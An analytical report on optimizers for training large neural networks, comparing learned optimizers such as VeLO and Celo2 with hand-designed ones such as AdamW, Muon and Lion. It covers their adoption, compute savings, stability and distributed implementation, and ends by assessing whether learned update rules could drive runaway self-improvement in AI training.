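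If VeLO did as well in one run as Adam in the best of 15, each task would save 14 runs, and VeLO would save as much compute as its training used after roughly 210,000 tasks of this size. If it saved only 10% of a single run, that would take 29 million runs. Thousands of users could plausibly reach 210,000 tasks, but *PyLO* reports that the community seldom uses VeLO.

This advantage is smaller for large models, because teams don't train the full model 15 times to choose a learning rate. If a team tunes on a small version that takes 1% as much compute as the final run, 15 trials add 15% to the final run's compute. An optimizer with no settings to tune could save at most that 15%.

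Celo2 saves none of this, because the user still has to search for its learning rate. If a single run takes 10 GPU-hours, testing the seven rates that Moudgil's team tried takes 70, more than fifteen times the GPU-hours used to meta-train Celo2.

Tuning also takes researchers' time, which compute figures leave out. The Adam settings for the largest Vision Transformers took more than a year of it. Other teams can copy those settings for similar models for free, just as they can download VeLO.

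## Which optimizers large training runs use, and why

Until 2024, most published recipes for training large language models used AdamW. Meta trained Llama 3 with it, and DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V3. Since then, several developers of open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) have switched to Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's newer pair of models, lists Muon as one of three main changes from DeepSeek-V3. According to PyTorch, Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon for Kimi K2, and Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. *Motif 3* (2026) also names Muon as the main optimizer.

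Some developers have kept AdamW. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a family of open models unrelated to Kimi K2, describes setting weight decay through AdamW's averaging timescale. This implies that the developers trained the models with AdamW.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Optimizer for most weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | 405 billion | AdamW |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | AdamW |
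| Moonlight (Moonshot AI) | 2025 | 16 billion | Muon |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 2025 | 1 trillion | MuonClip, a variant of Muon |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | 2026 | 744 billion | Muon |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | Muon |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Muon |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 2026 | 375 billion | AdamW |

Most of these are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router picks a few of many blocks, called experts, to process each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token.

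The table leaves out developers who keep their methods private. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the optimizers behind their flagship models, and neither do some open-weight developers. Liu and colleagues list the optimizer for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as "Unknown".

Among models with published recipes, Adam-style optimizers dominated large-scale training in 2024, but they no longer dominate among the largest models. Every model in the table still uses hand-designed optimizers. The Muon runs also use AdamW for a small share of the weights. DeepSeek uses it for the embeddings, the output layer, the normalization weights and a few biases and gates. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a width of 7,168, so its embeddings and output layer hold about 1.8 billion weights, or 0.1% of the total. Muon updates nearly all the rest.

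None of these runs used a neural learned optimizer. Moudgil and colleagues write that learned optimizers "have seen limited practical adoption", and hope their own work will eventually be good enough for training foundation models. Huang and colleagues call hand-designed optimizers the dominant choice in practice. Both groups build learned optimizers, so they have no reason to understate how widely these are used. The largest model either group trained has 1.3 billion parameters, about 1/1,200 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total. A company could still be using a learned optimizer without disclosing it.

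### How Muon reached large models

Muon first succeeded on small models. PyTorch reports that it trained 35% faster than AdamW in the nanoGPT speedrun, and that at 1.5 billion parameters it reached the level of GPT-2 XL about 25% faster. This advantage shrank when Liu's team at Moonshot AI moved to larger models and more tokens, so they made two changes to restore it.

One change was to add weight decay, which Jordan's original Muon rule lacked. The team trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, about five times the usual amount for that size. Muon without weight decay improved faster at first, but some weights kept growing. The weights and layer outputs eventually left the range in which bf16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise. Muon with weight decay finished with a lower validation loss than both the original Muon and AdamW.

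The other change was the factor √max(A, B), which keeps Muon's updates the same size for matrices of different shapes. The team tested it on an 800-million-parameter model whose feed-forward matrices were four times as wide as they were tall. Validation loss fell from 2.812 with the same factor for every matrix to 2.789 with a factor based on each matrix's shape. Rescaling each update to an exact size also gave 2.789, so the team chose the shape-based factor, which takes less computation. The multiplier of 0.2 came from measuring AdamW, whose updates are typically 0.2 to 0.4 times the learning rate.

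With these changes, Liu and colleagues trained Moonlight, which has 16 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token, on 5.7 trillion tokens. They also trained a twin with AdamW and otherwise identical settings, and compared the two after 1.2 trillion tokens. The scores are percentages:

| Test | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 45.3 | 43.2 |
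| HumanEval (programming) | 29.3 | 37.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.1 | 19.8 |

The model trained with Muon was clearly better at programming and mathematics, level on general knowledge and slightly worse on BBH. The team compared the models well before the learning rate had finished decaying, so the final ranking could differ.

Another problem with Muon in larger models is that attention scores can grow very large. These scores measure how relevant other tokens are to a given token, and the model computes them by multiplying that token's query by the other tokens' keys. MuonClip, the variant used for Kimi K2, adds a correction called QK-Clip. If the largest score in an attention head exceeds a threshold, the optimizer shrinks the two matrices that produce the queries and keys. For example, if the largest score is 400 and the threshold is 100, the optimizer halves both matrices,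 which divides the score by four.

*Motif 3* reports checking the attention scores every ten steps, with a threshold of 100 for most of the run and 200 for a later stage with passages of up to 256,000 tokens. DeepSeek instead avoided the problem by changing the model to normalize its queries and keys before multiplying them. Both are small changes, and each deals with one measurable quantity.

DeepSeek also changed the orthogonalization. It runs eight Newton-Schulz rounds with Jordan's coefficients, then two with a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, which bring the singular values close to 1. These last two rounds take a singular value of 0.7 to 0.97 and then 1.0004, and one of 1.2 to 1.05 and then 1.002. Liu and colleagues had found that ten rounds of the original iteration orthogonalized more accurately than five but did not produce a better model, so it is unclear how much DeepSeek gained from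 the extra rounds.

### How much compute Muon saves

Liu and colleagues claim that Muon needs about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. They trained five models, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with each optimizer. They searched for the best AdamW settings and reused them for Muon, which if anything favours AdamW. Then they fitted a curve to each set of results, where C is the compute:

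Muon: loss = 2.506 × C^(−0.052)

AdamW: loss = 2.608 × C^(−0.054)

The exponents differ slightly, and the AdamW curve falls faster. At equal loss, the share of AdamW's compute that Muon needs grows as C^0.038, or by about 9% for every tenfold increase in compute.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about 28,000 times as much compute as the largest model in this experiment (49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, against 1.5 billion and 39 billion). If the 52% holds for the experiment's largest model, the curves put Muon's share at about 77% at DeepSeek's scale. The published exponents are rounded to three decimal places, and that rounding alone allows anything from 63% to 94%. The experiment is good evidence for a large saving at about a billion parameters, but weak evidence for the size of the saving at a trillion.

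*Muon* (2025), a separate comparison on language models with mixture-of-experts layers, found that Muon needed 48 to 52% of AdamW's compute. With equal compute, Muon's final loss was 2 to 4% lower. The saving grew slightly with model size, whereas it shrank in Liu's curves. Both studies used far smaller models than those where Muon's saving matters most.

Muon's extra work at each step reduces the saving in clock time. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, which presents a faster version of the iteration, reports that orthogonalization takes 2 to 17% of total training time, depending on the setup. At 17%, each step takes about 1.2 times as long as it would without orthogonalization. A run that needs 52% of AdamW's steps would then take about 63% of AdamW's time. If it needed 94% of the steps, the pessimistic end of the extrapolation, Muon would be slower than AdamW.

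*Dion* (2025), a paper on a rival hand-designed optimizer, cast doubt on whether Muon could work at the largest scale. It estimated that in training Llama 3 405B, which took about a million steps, Muon would have needed around 24 seconds per step for the feed-forward matrices alone, or about nine months over the whole run. An earlier theoretical estimate had put the overhead at 0.5%, but it assumed that no chip repeats another's work, and the distributed Muon software of the time did repeat some.

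DeepSeek has since used Muon to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is four times as large as Llama 3 405B. Its architecture probably made this easier. Orthogonalizing a matrix takes more arithmetic per weight when the matrix's shorter side is longer. That side is 16,384 in Llama's feed-forward matrices but only 3,072 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's experts, so each Newton-Schulz round takes about a fifth as much arithmetic per weight. DeepSeek also used batches of up to 94 million tokens, almost six times Llama's, so it ran the optimizer less often per token. The objection in *Dion* may still apply to very large models without experts.

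### New optimizers against tuned ones

Some of the gains reported for new optimizers come from weak tuning of the old ones. For example, scaled weight decay for Muon lost most of its advantage over standard weight decay when Xin tuned both versions. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* had used settings common in large runs, including a weight decay coefficient of 0.1 for both versions.

The small advantage that remained after tuning appears to be real. The new version's loss was lower by 0.0026 bits per byte of text, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0018 to 0.0034, and at the smallest model size it did better with all four random seeds. Its advantage grew with model size, as the original team had predicted. Xin's largest model has only 15 million active parameters, so nobody knows yet how large the advantage would be at a billion.

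Xin's results show why a shared setting is unfair. The product of the learning rate and the weight decay matters most, and it sets how quickly old updates fade from the weights. The best product for the new version was 1.40 times the best product for the standard one at the smallest model size and 1.91 times at the largest, so a setting that suits one version suits the other less and less as the model grows.

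Muon is not very sensitive to most of its settings. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, the researchers trained a 130-million-parameter language model with Muon and changed one setting at a time. The loss was 3.464 with their reference settings, and nine of twelve changes moved it by 0.01 or less. But changing the learning-rate decay from 0.8 to 0.2 raised the loss to 3.516. That 0.052 increase is about a hundred times the gap between Muon and the best version of Celo2 on a model of similar size. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but a small mistake in the schedule could easily hide or create a win as small as that gap.

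A company with a well-tuned AdamW recipe therefore has good reason to discount a reported gain until somebody has tuned both optimizers. Muon's gain held up well enough for several companies to switch, since the settings of Liu's AdamW baseline had been chosen through a search. The equivalent test for learned optimizers would be a comparison with a tuned Muon. Muon did better than the learned optimizer in Huang's experiments at 1.3 billion parameters.

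### Failed runs and run length

Large runs can become unstable even with hand-designed optimizers. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the loss spiked repeatedly while its models were training with Muon, and that rolling back to an earlier checkpoint helped only until the spikes returned. *K2-Horizon* also reports loss spikes, and its largest model had to be rolled back to earlier checkpoints.

They traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. One remedy limited certain values inside these layers to between −10 and 10. The other let the router choose experts using the model's weights from a few steps earlier. This adds about 20% to the time per step, so the software switches it on only after a spike and a short rollback, and later switches it off.

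Large training runs can already become unstable for many reasons, so developers are reluctant to risk another, and learned optimizers have a poor record on long runs. Based on their token counts and largest batches, DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained for at least 350,000 steps and V4-Flash for at least 420,000. Both runs are much longer than those on which VeLO performs as well as hand-designed optimizers, and at least seven times as long as Celo2's longest test.

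A failed large training run also costs far more than a failed research test. Muon's developers and users scaled it from a speedrun model to 16 billion parameters and then to a trillion, fixing one problem at a time. But a company has no reason to pay for larger tests of a learned optimizer that starts to fail at half a billion parameters, as VeLO did.

### Settings that carry over from small models

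Tuning a trillion-parameter model by trial and error is too expensive, so developers choose settings on small models and extrapolate. In Liu's AdamW search, the learning rate fell smoothly from 0.00095 at 399 million parameters to 0.00083 at 1.5 billion. *K2-Horizon* used small experiments to choose learning rates for different model sizes. It also tested whether a learning rate still works as the total number of experts grows while the model's width and the number of active experts stay fixed.

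That team's way of setting weight decay also helps with extrapolation. With decoupled weight decay, old updates fade over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's peak learning rate of 0.0002 and weight decay of 0.1, that is 50,000 steps, or about a seventh of the run. An engineer can lengthen this timescale in proportion to the run. However, Xin's results show that the best product of η and λ can still change with model size.

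Muon spread partly because Liu's scaling lets it use the learning rate and weight decay already tuned for AdamW. DeepSeek used the same scaling with a multiplier of 0.18 instead of 0.2. DeepSeek's learning rate for V4-Flash stayed at 0.00027 for most of the run and then fell to a tenth of that.

VeLO has no learning rate to carry over, which is convenient unless a run diverges. An engineer using AdamW can then lower the learning rate, but one using VeLO can only change the declared run length or add a penalty outside the optimizer. Celo2 does have a learning rate, and its best value changed less with model size than AdamW's did, so this objection is weaker against the newer learned optimizers than against VeLO.

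### Behaviour that engineers can diagnose

Each problem with Muon at scale had a measurable cause, such as growing weights, updates of the wrong size or large attention scores. Engineers fixed these problems with short formulas and didn't have to retrain the optimizer. Metz and colleagues could also diagnose VeLO's growing weights, but they had to add a penalty outside the optimizer, because changing VeLO's update rule would have required more meta-training.

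DeepSeek also put a lot of work into making its runs reproducible. It wrote software that gives bit-for-bit identical results when engineers repeat a computation, partly so that they can find the numerical cause of a loss spike. This would work with a learned optimizer too, since a small network with fixed weights is as deterministic as Adam. Engineers could find which update went wrong, but explaining why the network produced it could be much harder.

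Moudgil and colleagues trained their language models with 32-bit numbers to distinguish instability caused by the learned optimizer from instability caused by low precision. Large runs use lower precision for speed, so a developer would face both kinds of instability at once. The one stable 16-bit run that Moudgil and colleagues report, on a Vision Transformer, is encouraging, but the model was small.

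### Splitting the work between chips

The chips that train a large model split the optimizer's memory among them. AdamW treats each weight separately, so a chip can update any piece of a matrix on its own. Muon has to orthogonalize the whole matrix, so in Liu's version the chips gather the pieces, compute the full update, and then keep only their own parts. This raises communication by up to 25%.

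DeepSeek assigns whole matrices to chips and balances the load, giving each chip at most five matrices from outside the experts. The remaining imbalance adds less than 10% to memory use. DeepSeek found that Newton-Schulz stays stable in bf16, and it also sends the experts' gradients in bf16, which halves that traffic. The Motif team moves some of the optimizer's data from GPU memory to main memory.

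This took a lot of engineering, which the companies did because they expected Muon's savings to justify the effort. Difficulty alone therefore cannot explain why they have not adopted learned optimizers. A design that runs one small network per weight, such as small_fc, is in some ways easier to split across chips than Muon, because the chips need to exchange only a few totals per matrix. Celo2 has the same difficulty as Muon and could use the same solutions.

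### Changes during a run and fine-tuning

Training settings usually change during a large run. For V4, DeepSeek increased the batch size early on, lengthened the training passages from 4,000 tokens to a million, and switched to a sparser form of attention partway through. Moonlight's learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak, rose again over 100 steps, and then fell to zero over the last 500 billion tokens, which contained the best data.

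Developers can make such changes with AdamW or Muon because they control the schedule. VeLO sets its own schedule, and it had trouble even when a run only continued past its planned end. Celo2 would probably handle such changes better because its user sets the schedule, but its practice runs did not include them either.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Liu and colleagues tested all four combinations of optimizers on the two Moonlight twins, and these are the scores in percent:

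| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | MMLU | HumanEval | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Muon | 55.7 | 57.3 | 68.0 |
| AdamW | Muon | 55.3 | 53.7 | 62.1 |
| Muon | AdamW | 50.2 | 52.4 | 64.9 |
| AdamW | AdamW | 52.0 | 53.1 | 64.6 |

Using Muon for both pretraining and fine-tuning gave the best score on every test. Switching between optimizers gave mixed results, and the model pretrained with AdamW did worse on GSM8K after fine-tuning with Muon than with AdamW. Qwen2.5-7B, a public model, scored 85.8% on GSM8K after fine-tuning with Muon and 89.8% with Adam, and Muon was slightly behind on the three other tests. A company that already has good models trained with AdamW therefore gains little from Muon until it pretrains a new one. The same would probably apply to a learned optimizer, since VeLO had trouble continuing training that Adam had started, even on a small image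 classifier.

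## Whether learned update rules let AI speed up its own training

A learned optimizer is a neural network, so one learned optimizer can in principle train the next. If each generation trained its successor better than the one before, each improvement would help produce the next. Compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, offer a modest precedent, because a new compiler eventually becomes complete enough to compile itself. Metz and colleagues had that milestone in mind when they used a learned optimizer to train others in 2020, and the group tried again in 2021 and 2022.

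### Optimizers that train optimizers

In meta-training, Adam usually turns each meta-gradient into a change in θ. For the 2020 experiment, Metz and colleagues instead used their finished learned optimizer, which they had meta-trained on about 6,000 tasks. With it, they trained several new optimizers from random weights, updating θ 10,000 times for each. To score a new optimizer, they used it to train 100 models for 10,000 steps, with five random starts per model, and averaged the validation losses. For comparison, they also trained new optimizers with Adam at two learning rates, 0.00003 (their usual setting for meta-training) and 0.001 (the best setting for a run of 10,000 updates).

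The learned optimizer trained new optimizers about as well as Adam did, which surprised the team because none of its practice tasks resembled training an optimizer. Beyond 10,000 updates, however, the new optimizers got worse. The team suspected that the learned optimizer needed longer practice runs, since its runs had been 10,000 steps long.

Matching Adam is a good result for an optimizer used on a task so far from those it was trained on, but it is not self-improvement, because the new optimizers were no better than those Adam produced in the same number of updates. A third generation would therefore have had no gain to build on. The run was also short. Huang and colleagues updated θ 100,000 times when meta-training ELO, ten times as many updates as the 2020 optimizer could make before its results declined.

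In 2021 the group started instead from learned optimizers with random weights and had them train themselves, using a form of population-based training, which copies the better members of a population over the worse ones. Progress was slow at first, because a random optimizer is a poor trainer, but it sped up as the optimizers got better at training themselves. This is the one clear feedback loop in the three experiments. But the optimizers started far below Adam's level, so their fast improvement there is weak evidence that they would keep improving beyond it. Metz and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the optimizers from both attempts were not reliable enough to handle meta-training alone.

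The 2022 paper adds a series of tests with VeLO as the trainer, in order of increasing difficulty:

| What VeLO trained | Result |
|---|---|
| Small optimizers on one task each, meta-gradients from evolution strategies (three set-ups) | Level with tuned Adam or better in two, diverged in the third; never beat heavily tuned NAdamW |
| Small optimizers on one task each, meta-gradients from differentiation (five set-ups) | Level with tuned Adam or better in all five, with unstable training curves |
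| One small network for every weight, on four tiny image datasets | Level with tuned Adam |
| VeLO's own design, on the same four datasets | Diverged with a batch of 32, behind tuned Adam with 128 |
| The 2020 design, at full scale | Steady progress |
| VeLO's own design, at full scale | Diverged after about 500 updates |

The two full-scale tests used about 4,000 machines and 20,480 practice tasks per update. After a modest amount of training, both new optimizers matched tuned Adam on more than half of the evaluation tasks, but neither surpassed it. The test of VeLO's design lasted 1.2 days, and the test of the older design lasted 3 days. If each machine had one chip, the tests used about 160 and 390 TPU-months, or 4% and 10% of the compute used to meta-train VeLO. VeLO, which was trained with Adam, could not train its own successor.

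VeLO did best on tasks most like those it was trained on. Those included training small learned optimizers on runs of 1 to 100 steps, and the five set-ups in which VeLO never lost to Adam used runs of 10 to 100 steps. Noisy meta-gradients explain part of the trouble elsewhere, since training became much more stable when Metz and colleagues quadrupled the batch size. They also suspected VeLO's architecture, in which one network's outputs become another network's weights. The older design has no such step, and its steady progress at full scale fits that explanation. The team called this result promising but concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach".

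Newer learned optimizers that need less compute still depend on hand-designed ones too. Huang and colleagues meta-train ELO with AdamW and a cosine learning-rate schedule in the outer process, and in the inner process its network at first imitates updates from Adam or Muon.

### Rules that machines find and people can read

A machine can also search for an update rule in the form of an equation or a short program. Such a rule needs no extra network at each training step, and engineers can read it, edit it and apply it to a model of any size. Researchers had already evolved a learning rule for a network of four neurons in the 1990s, but as late as 2016 the networks in such experiments had only about 100 weights.

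*Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Bello, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) moved the search to ordinary image classifiers. A recurrent controller network wrote rules in groups of five symbols: two inputs, a function for each input, and an operation that combines the results. Adam needs only one group, with m̂ and v̂ as inputs, "leave unchanged" and "square root" as functions, and division as the operation. Longer rules had up to four groups. Each rule was used to train a two-layer convolutional network on small photographs for five passes through the data, after a quick trial of seven learning rates. The network's validation accuracy was the controller's reward, and Adam trained the controller. A search usually finished within a day on 100 CPUs.

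Many of the best rules compared the sign of the gradient g with the sign of its running average m. The team named two of them:

PowerSign: update = η g · e^(sign(g) · sign(m))

AddSign: update = η g · (1 + sign(g) · sign(m))

PowerSign changes a gradient of 0.2 to 0.54 if the average of recent gradients has the same sign, and to 0.07 if it has the opposite sign. AddSign changes it to 0.4 or 0. Like momentum, both rules move a weight further when recent gradients agree. Bello and colleagues reported gains of up to 0.4 percentage points in accuracy on ImageNet with a mobile-sized model, and up to 0.7 points of BLEU, a quality score that runs from 0 to 100, on English–German translation. These are the team's best results, and it had first tried dozens of its top rules on a larger network.

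Other researchers reused the two rules in *Optimizer Amalgamation* (2022), which includes them with Adam, RMSprop, SGD and momentum among six "teachers" for a learned optimizer. This shows some interest in the rules but doesn't test whether they beat Adam. The Google team that later found Lion judged that rules from this kind of search had not reached the state of the art. It attributed this to the fixed list of inputs, which stopped the search from changing how the optimizer keeps its momentum.

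*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), by contrast, gave the search almost nothing to start from. Each candidate was a program with three parts, one to set up the memory, one to predict and one to learn, built from 65 operations at the level of high-school mathematics. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives. Evolution started with a population of empty programs. In each cycle it picked ten at random, copied the best with one random change, and removed the oldest program in the population.

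Good programs are extremely rare in such a space, as few as one in 10¹² even for a trivial task. The software could test up to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core, so 1,000 cores could test about four trillion in five days. Random search would find only a handful of good ones in that time. Evolutionary search did much better and arrived at a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent. On pairs of classes from a set of small photographs, it also found normalized gradients and weight averaging. When Real and colleagues started it from an existing algorithm, it added something like dropout if data were scarce, and a decaying learning rate if training had to be fast. Researchers already knew all of these techniques, so the experiment is better evidence that machines can rediscover training methods than that they can find better ones.

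### Lion

The best-known rule from such a search is Lion. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) started its evolutionary search from AdamW, written as a short program, and let the search insert, delete or change statements built from 45 mathematical functions. Starting from AdamW mattered, since a random search through more than two million programs found nothing close to it.

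Each candidate trained a small model for up to 20 minutes on one chip. A single search used 100 chips for about three days, and the whole effort took about 3,000 TPU-days, not counting the later tests on larger models. That is roughly 100 TPU-months, a fortieth of what VeLO used.

In the winning program, one line divided a momentum average by the square root of its own square. Adam's divisor smooths over many steps, whereas this division leaves only the sign, +1 or −1. The program also passed gradients through an arcsine and a clipping step, and the team deleted both because the results did not suffer. Two other lines mixed the gradient into the momentum with odd constants, 0.899 and 1.109. Multiplied out, they amount to one running average that keeps 99.7% of its old value at each step, and the team simplified this to a default of 99%. The finished rule is:

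uₜ = sign(β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ)

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η (uₜ + λ wₜ)

mₜ = β₂ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ

with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99. Suppose the average m is 0.01 and the new gradient is −0.05. The sum is 0.009 − 0.005, which is positive, so the weight moves down despite the negative gradient. A gradient opposed to the average changes the direction only if it is more than nine times as large. Apart from weight decay, every weight moves by exactly η. Lion stores one average per weight instead of Adam's two, and in the team's experiments it usually ran 2 to 15% more steps per second.

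The search had the same problem as meta-training. In many runs, the score on the small practice models kept rising while results on a task about 500 times larger got worse. This began early in half of 50 searches. The team therefore filtered the candidates on tasks 10 times and then 100 times the size of the practice tasks, though the target models were more than 10,000 times the size.

These are some of the team's own comparisons:

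| Training run | Rival | Lion's result |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer (87 million parameters), ImageNet | AdamW | 77.44% accuracy against 75.48% |
| The same model with strong data augmentation | AdamW | 80.77% against 80.12% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | AdamW | 76.45% against 76.34% |
| Image generator, 256 × 256 pixels | AdamW | Same quality in 2.3 times fewer steps |
| Language model, 731 million parameters, books | AdamW | Same loss with about half the compute |
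| Language models, 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | Adafactor | No difference in loss |

The last two rows matter most for large-scale training. Lion's twofold saving on a model with 731 million parameters disappeared on models with 1.1 billion or more. Model size may not be the cause, because the data, the batch size and the optimizer Lion was compared with also changed between the two experiments. The larger models scored slightly higher on language tests when trained with Lion. At 7.5 billion parameters, for example, the average over 21 understanding tasks was 61.7 with Lion and 61.3 without it. Chen and colleagues report that Lion's advantage over AdamW is not statistically significant on some of the largest datasets, and that it shrinks with strong augmentation or batches below 64.

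Lion's record outside that team is mixed. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a survey, credits Lion with fast learning and low memory use, and notes that Google uses it to train a model that predicts clicks on advertisements. It also warns that Lion's abrupt switch between +1 and −1 can cause convergence problems in some models. A later variant, RLion, replaces the sign with an arctangent, which changes smoothly. None of the published large language model recipes compared earlier used Lion.

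A more recent search suggests why machine-found rules may not work well outside the conditions they were found in. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a rule that also uses signs to update weights but keeps Adam's averages. The search used 500-step training runs and produced β₁ = 0.855 and β₂ = 0.936. With that β₂, the average of squared gradients covers about 16 steps, against about 1,000 in Adam. Such a short averaging window may suit a 500-step run, and the researchers say longer training needs investigation. The rule also drops Adam's bias correction and adds a learning-rate warm-up. The researchers think the two may be redundant because both keep the first steps from being too large.

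### One saving or a chain of savings

A better optimizer lets the same compute produce a better model. Suppose a company's compute doubles every year because it buys more chips, and a new optimizer halves the compute needed for a given loss. The company then has the equivalent of 2, 4, 8 and 16 units over four years instead of 1, 2, 4 and 8. It stays one year ahead of where it would have been, because the optimizer doesn't change how fast its compute grows. An optimizer that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.3 gives a constant lead of about four and a half months.

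Runaway improvement is different because each gain has to produce the next. Let s be the first saving, and let k be the size of each later saving relative to the one before it, counted in doublings. After n rounds:

total saving = s^(1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹)

If the first saving is a factor of 2 and k = 0.5, the second is a factor of 1.41 and the third 1.19. This is where ten rounds lead:

| k | Total after a first saving of 1.3 | Total after a first saving of 2 |
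|---|---|---|
| 0 (the first saving leads to nothing) | 1.3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 14 | 1,024 |
| 1.1 | 65 | 63,000 |

If the first round saves a factor of s, and each later round saves the previous round's factor raised to the power k, then the total saving cannot exceed s^(1/(1 − k)) when k is below 1. At k = 1 every round saves the same factor, and above 1 the savings grow. The total depends much more on k than on s, but a benchmark that compares two optimizers measures only s. Using a learned optimizer to train itself could measure k. A 2020 experiment did this, but the saving over Adam was a factor of about 1, which is almost no saving. Because 1 raised to any power is 1, that result can't be used to estimate k.

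Savings from different optimizers do not automatically multiply. A company that replaces AdamW with Lion and then Lion with Muon keeps only Muon's saving over AdamW. Using a learned optimizer to meta-train the next one also saves little when meta-training takes little compute. If a learned optimizer trained Celo2's successor twice as fast as Adam, it would save about two GPU-hours. At VeLO's scale the same speedup would save 2,000 TPU-months, but VeLO diverged at that scale when it was used to train an optimizer of its own design.

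The other route is indirect. A better optimizer produces a better model, which helps researchers find the next optimizer. On the curve that Liu and colleagues fitted for Muon, twice the compute lowers a language model's loss by about 3.5%, and 1.3 times the compute lowers it by about 1.4%. For k to reach 1 by this route, a model with a 3.5% lower loss would have to find another twofold saving in compute that its predecessor could not have found. That is possible, since a small difference in loss can go with a larger difference in ability, but none of the optimizer experiments measures whether it happens.

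Faster training also speeds up only the part of research that waits for training runs:

speedup of research = 1 / ((1 − q) + q/s)

If researchers spend half their time waiting for training runs, an optimizer that makes training 1.3 times as fast makes research 1.13 times as fast, and one that makes training twice as fast makes research 1.33 times as fast. Even instantaneous training would only double the speed of research.

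### The argument about runaway improvement

Chen and colleagues argue that black-box learned optimizers trained on a limited number of small tasks struggle with much larger models and much longer runs. VeLO, the best-funded learned optimizer, fell behind on both. According to *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, VeLO's promised ability to handle new kinds of task was a key justification for the cost of its meta-training. VeLO's developers concluded that self-improvement remained out of reach.

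It is fairly reasonable to infer from these findings that learned weight updates are a weak route to runaway improvement. A loop that speeds up AI development has to work on the runs that use most of the compute, and VeLO was unstable on those runs. However, this inference relies heavily on a single meta-training run from 2022.

One reply is that learned optimizers no longer need as much compute to meta-train as VeLO did. Metz and colleagues predicted such a drop in 2022. They compared meta-training with neural architecture search, the automated design of networks, which at first needed hundreds of chips and later needed several orders of magnitude less compute. They expected partial practice runs and persistent evolution strategies to bring a similar reduction. ELO uses both, and Huang and colleagues describe its Celo2 version, which was meta-trained in less than 7 GPU-hours, as competitive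 with Muon on language models.

This reply is strong on cost but weaker on self-improvement. A company that already uses Muon would gain almost nothing from a learned optimizer that only matches it, so the first saving s is close to 1.

A second reply is that nobody has yet combined the new designs with large-scale meta-training. Moudgil and colleagues expect that meta-training on language models would improve Celo2. Metz and colleagues predict that, as compute and data grow, meta-learned algorithms will replace every hand-designed part of machine learning, including loss functions and training schedules. A serious test would take little compute by industry standards. A thousand times Celo2's meta-training compute is 4,500 GPU-hours, less than 1/600 of what VeLO took.

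It is uncertain how much this would add. Celo2's orthogonalization leaves its network in control of little except the directions of each update, which probably limits how much the network could improve with more training. Removing the orthogonalization would give the network more to learn, but it might also bring back the instability.

The third reply is that AI could write better update rules without producing any weight updates itself. Real and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both argue that a rule written in symbols is easier to interpret and transfer than a network. They were discussing research methods, so applying their argument to self-improvement is again an inference. Readable rules might also be safer, because a three-line rule leaves much less room for hidden behaviour than a network with thousands of weights. Metz and colleagues noted in 2020 that other researchers had named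 learned optimizers as a possible source of "alignment drift", in which an advanced AI system comes to behave in ways its makers did not intend, though they saw no immediate danger in their own optimizer.

A language-model agent could take over proposing new programs in Lion's search, which random changes did badly. By the end of a search, about 89% of the new programs were duplicates of earlier ones, and about 70% of the statements in the programs had no effect. The duplicates used almost no compute, because the software recognized them without running them. But each search still ran 20,000 to 30,000 programs, and an agent that knows the literature on optimizers might need far fewer. It could also look for savings outside the update rule, like the one people found in *PyLO*, where reorganizing the GPU code cut VeLO's update time by a factor of seven.

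Even with better proposals, new rules would still need testing on large models. If a practice task takes 20 minutes on one chip, a task 10,000 times the size takes about 140 TPU-days. Lion's search budget of 3,000 TPU-days would cover about 21 such tests. Only tests of this kind showed that Lion had no advantage on the largest language models, so an agent that proposes rules quickly would still have to wait for the same large runs as a human researcher.
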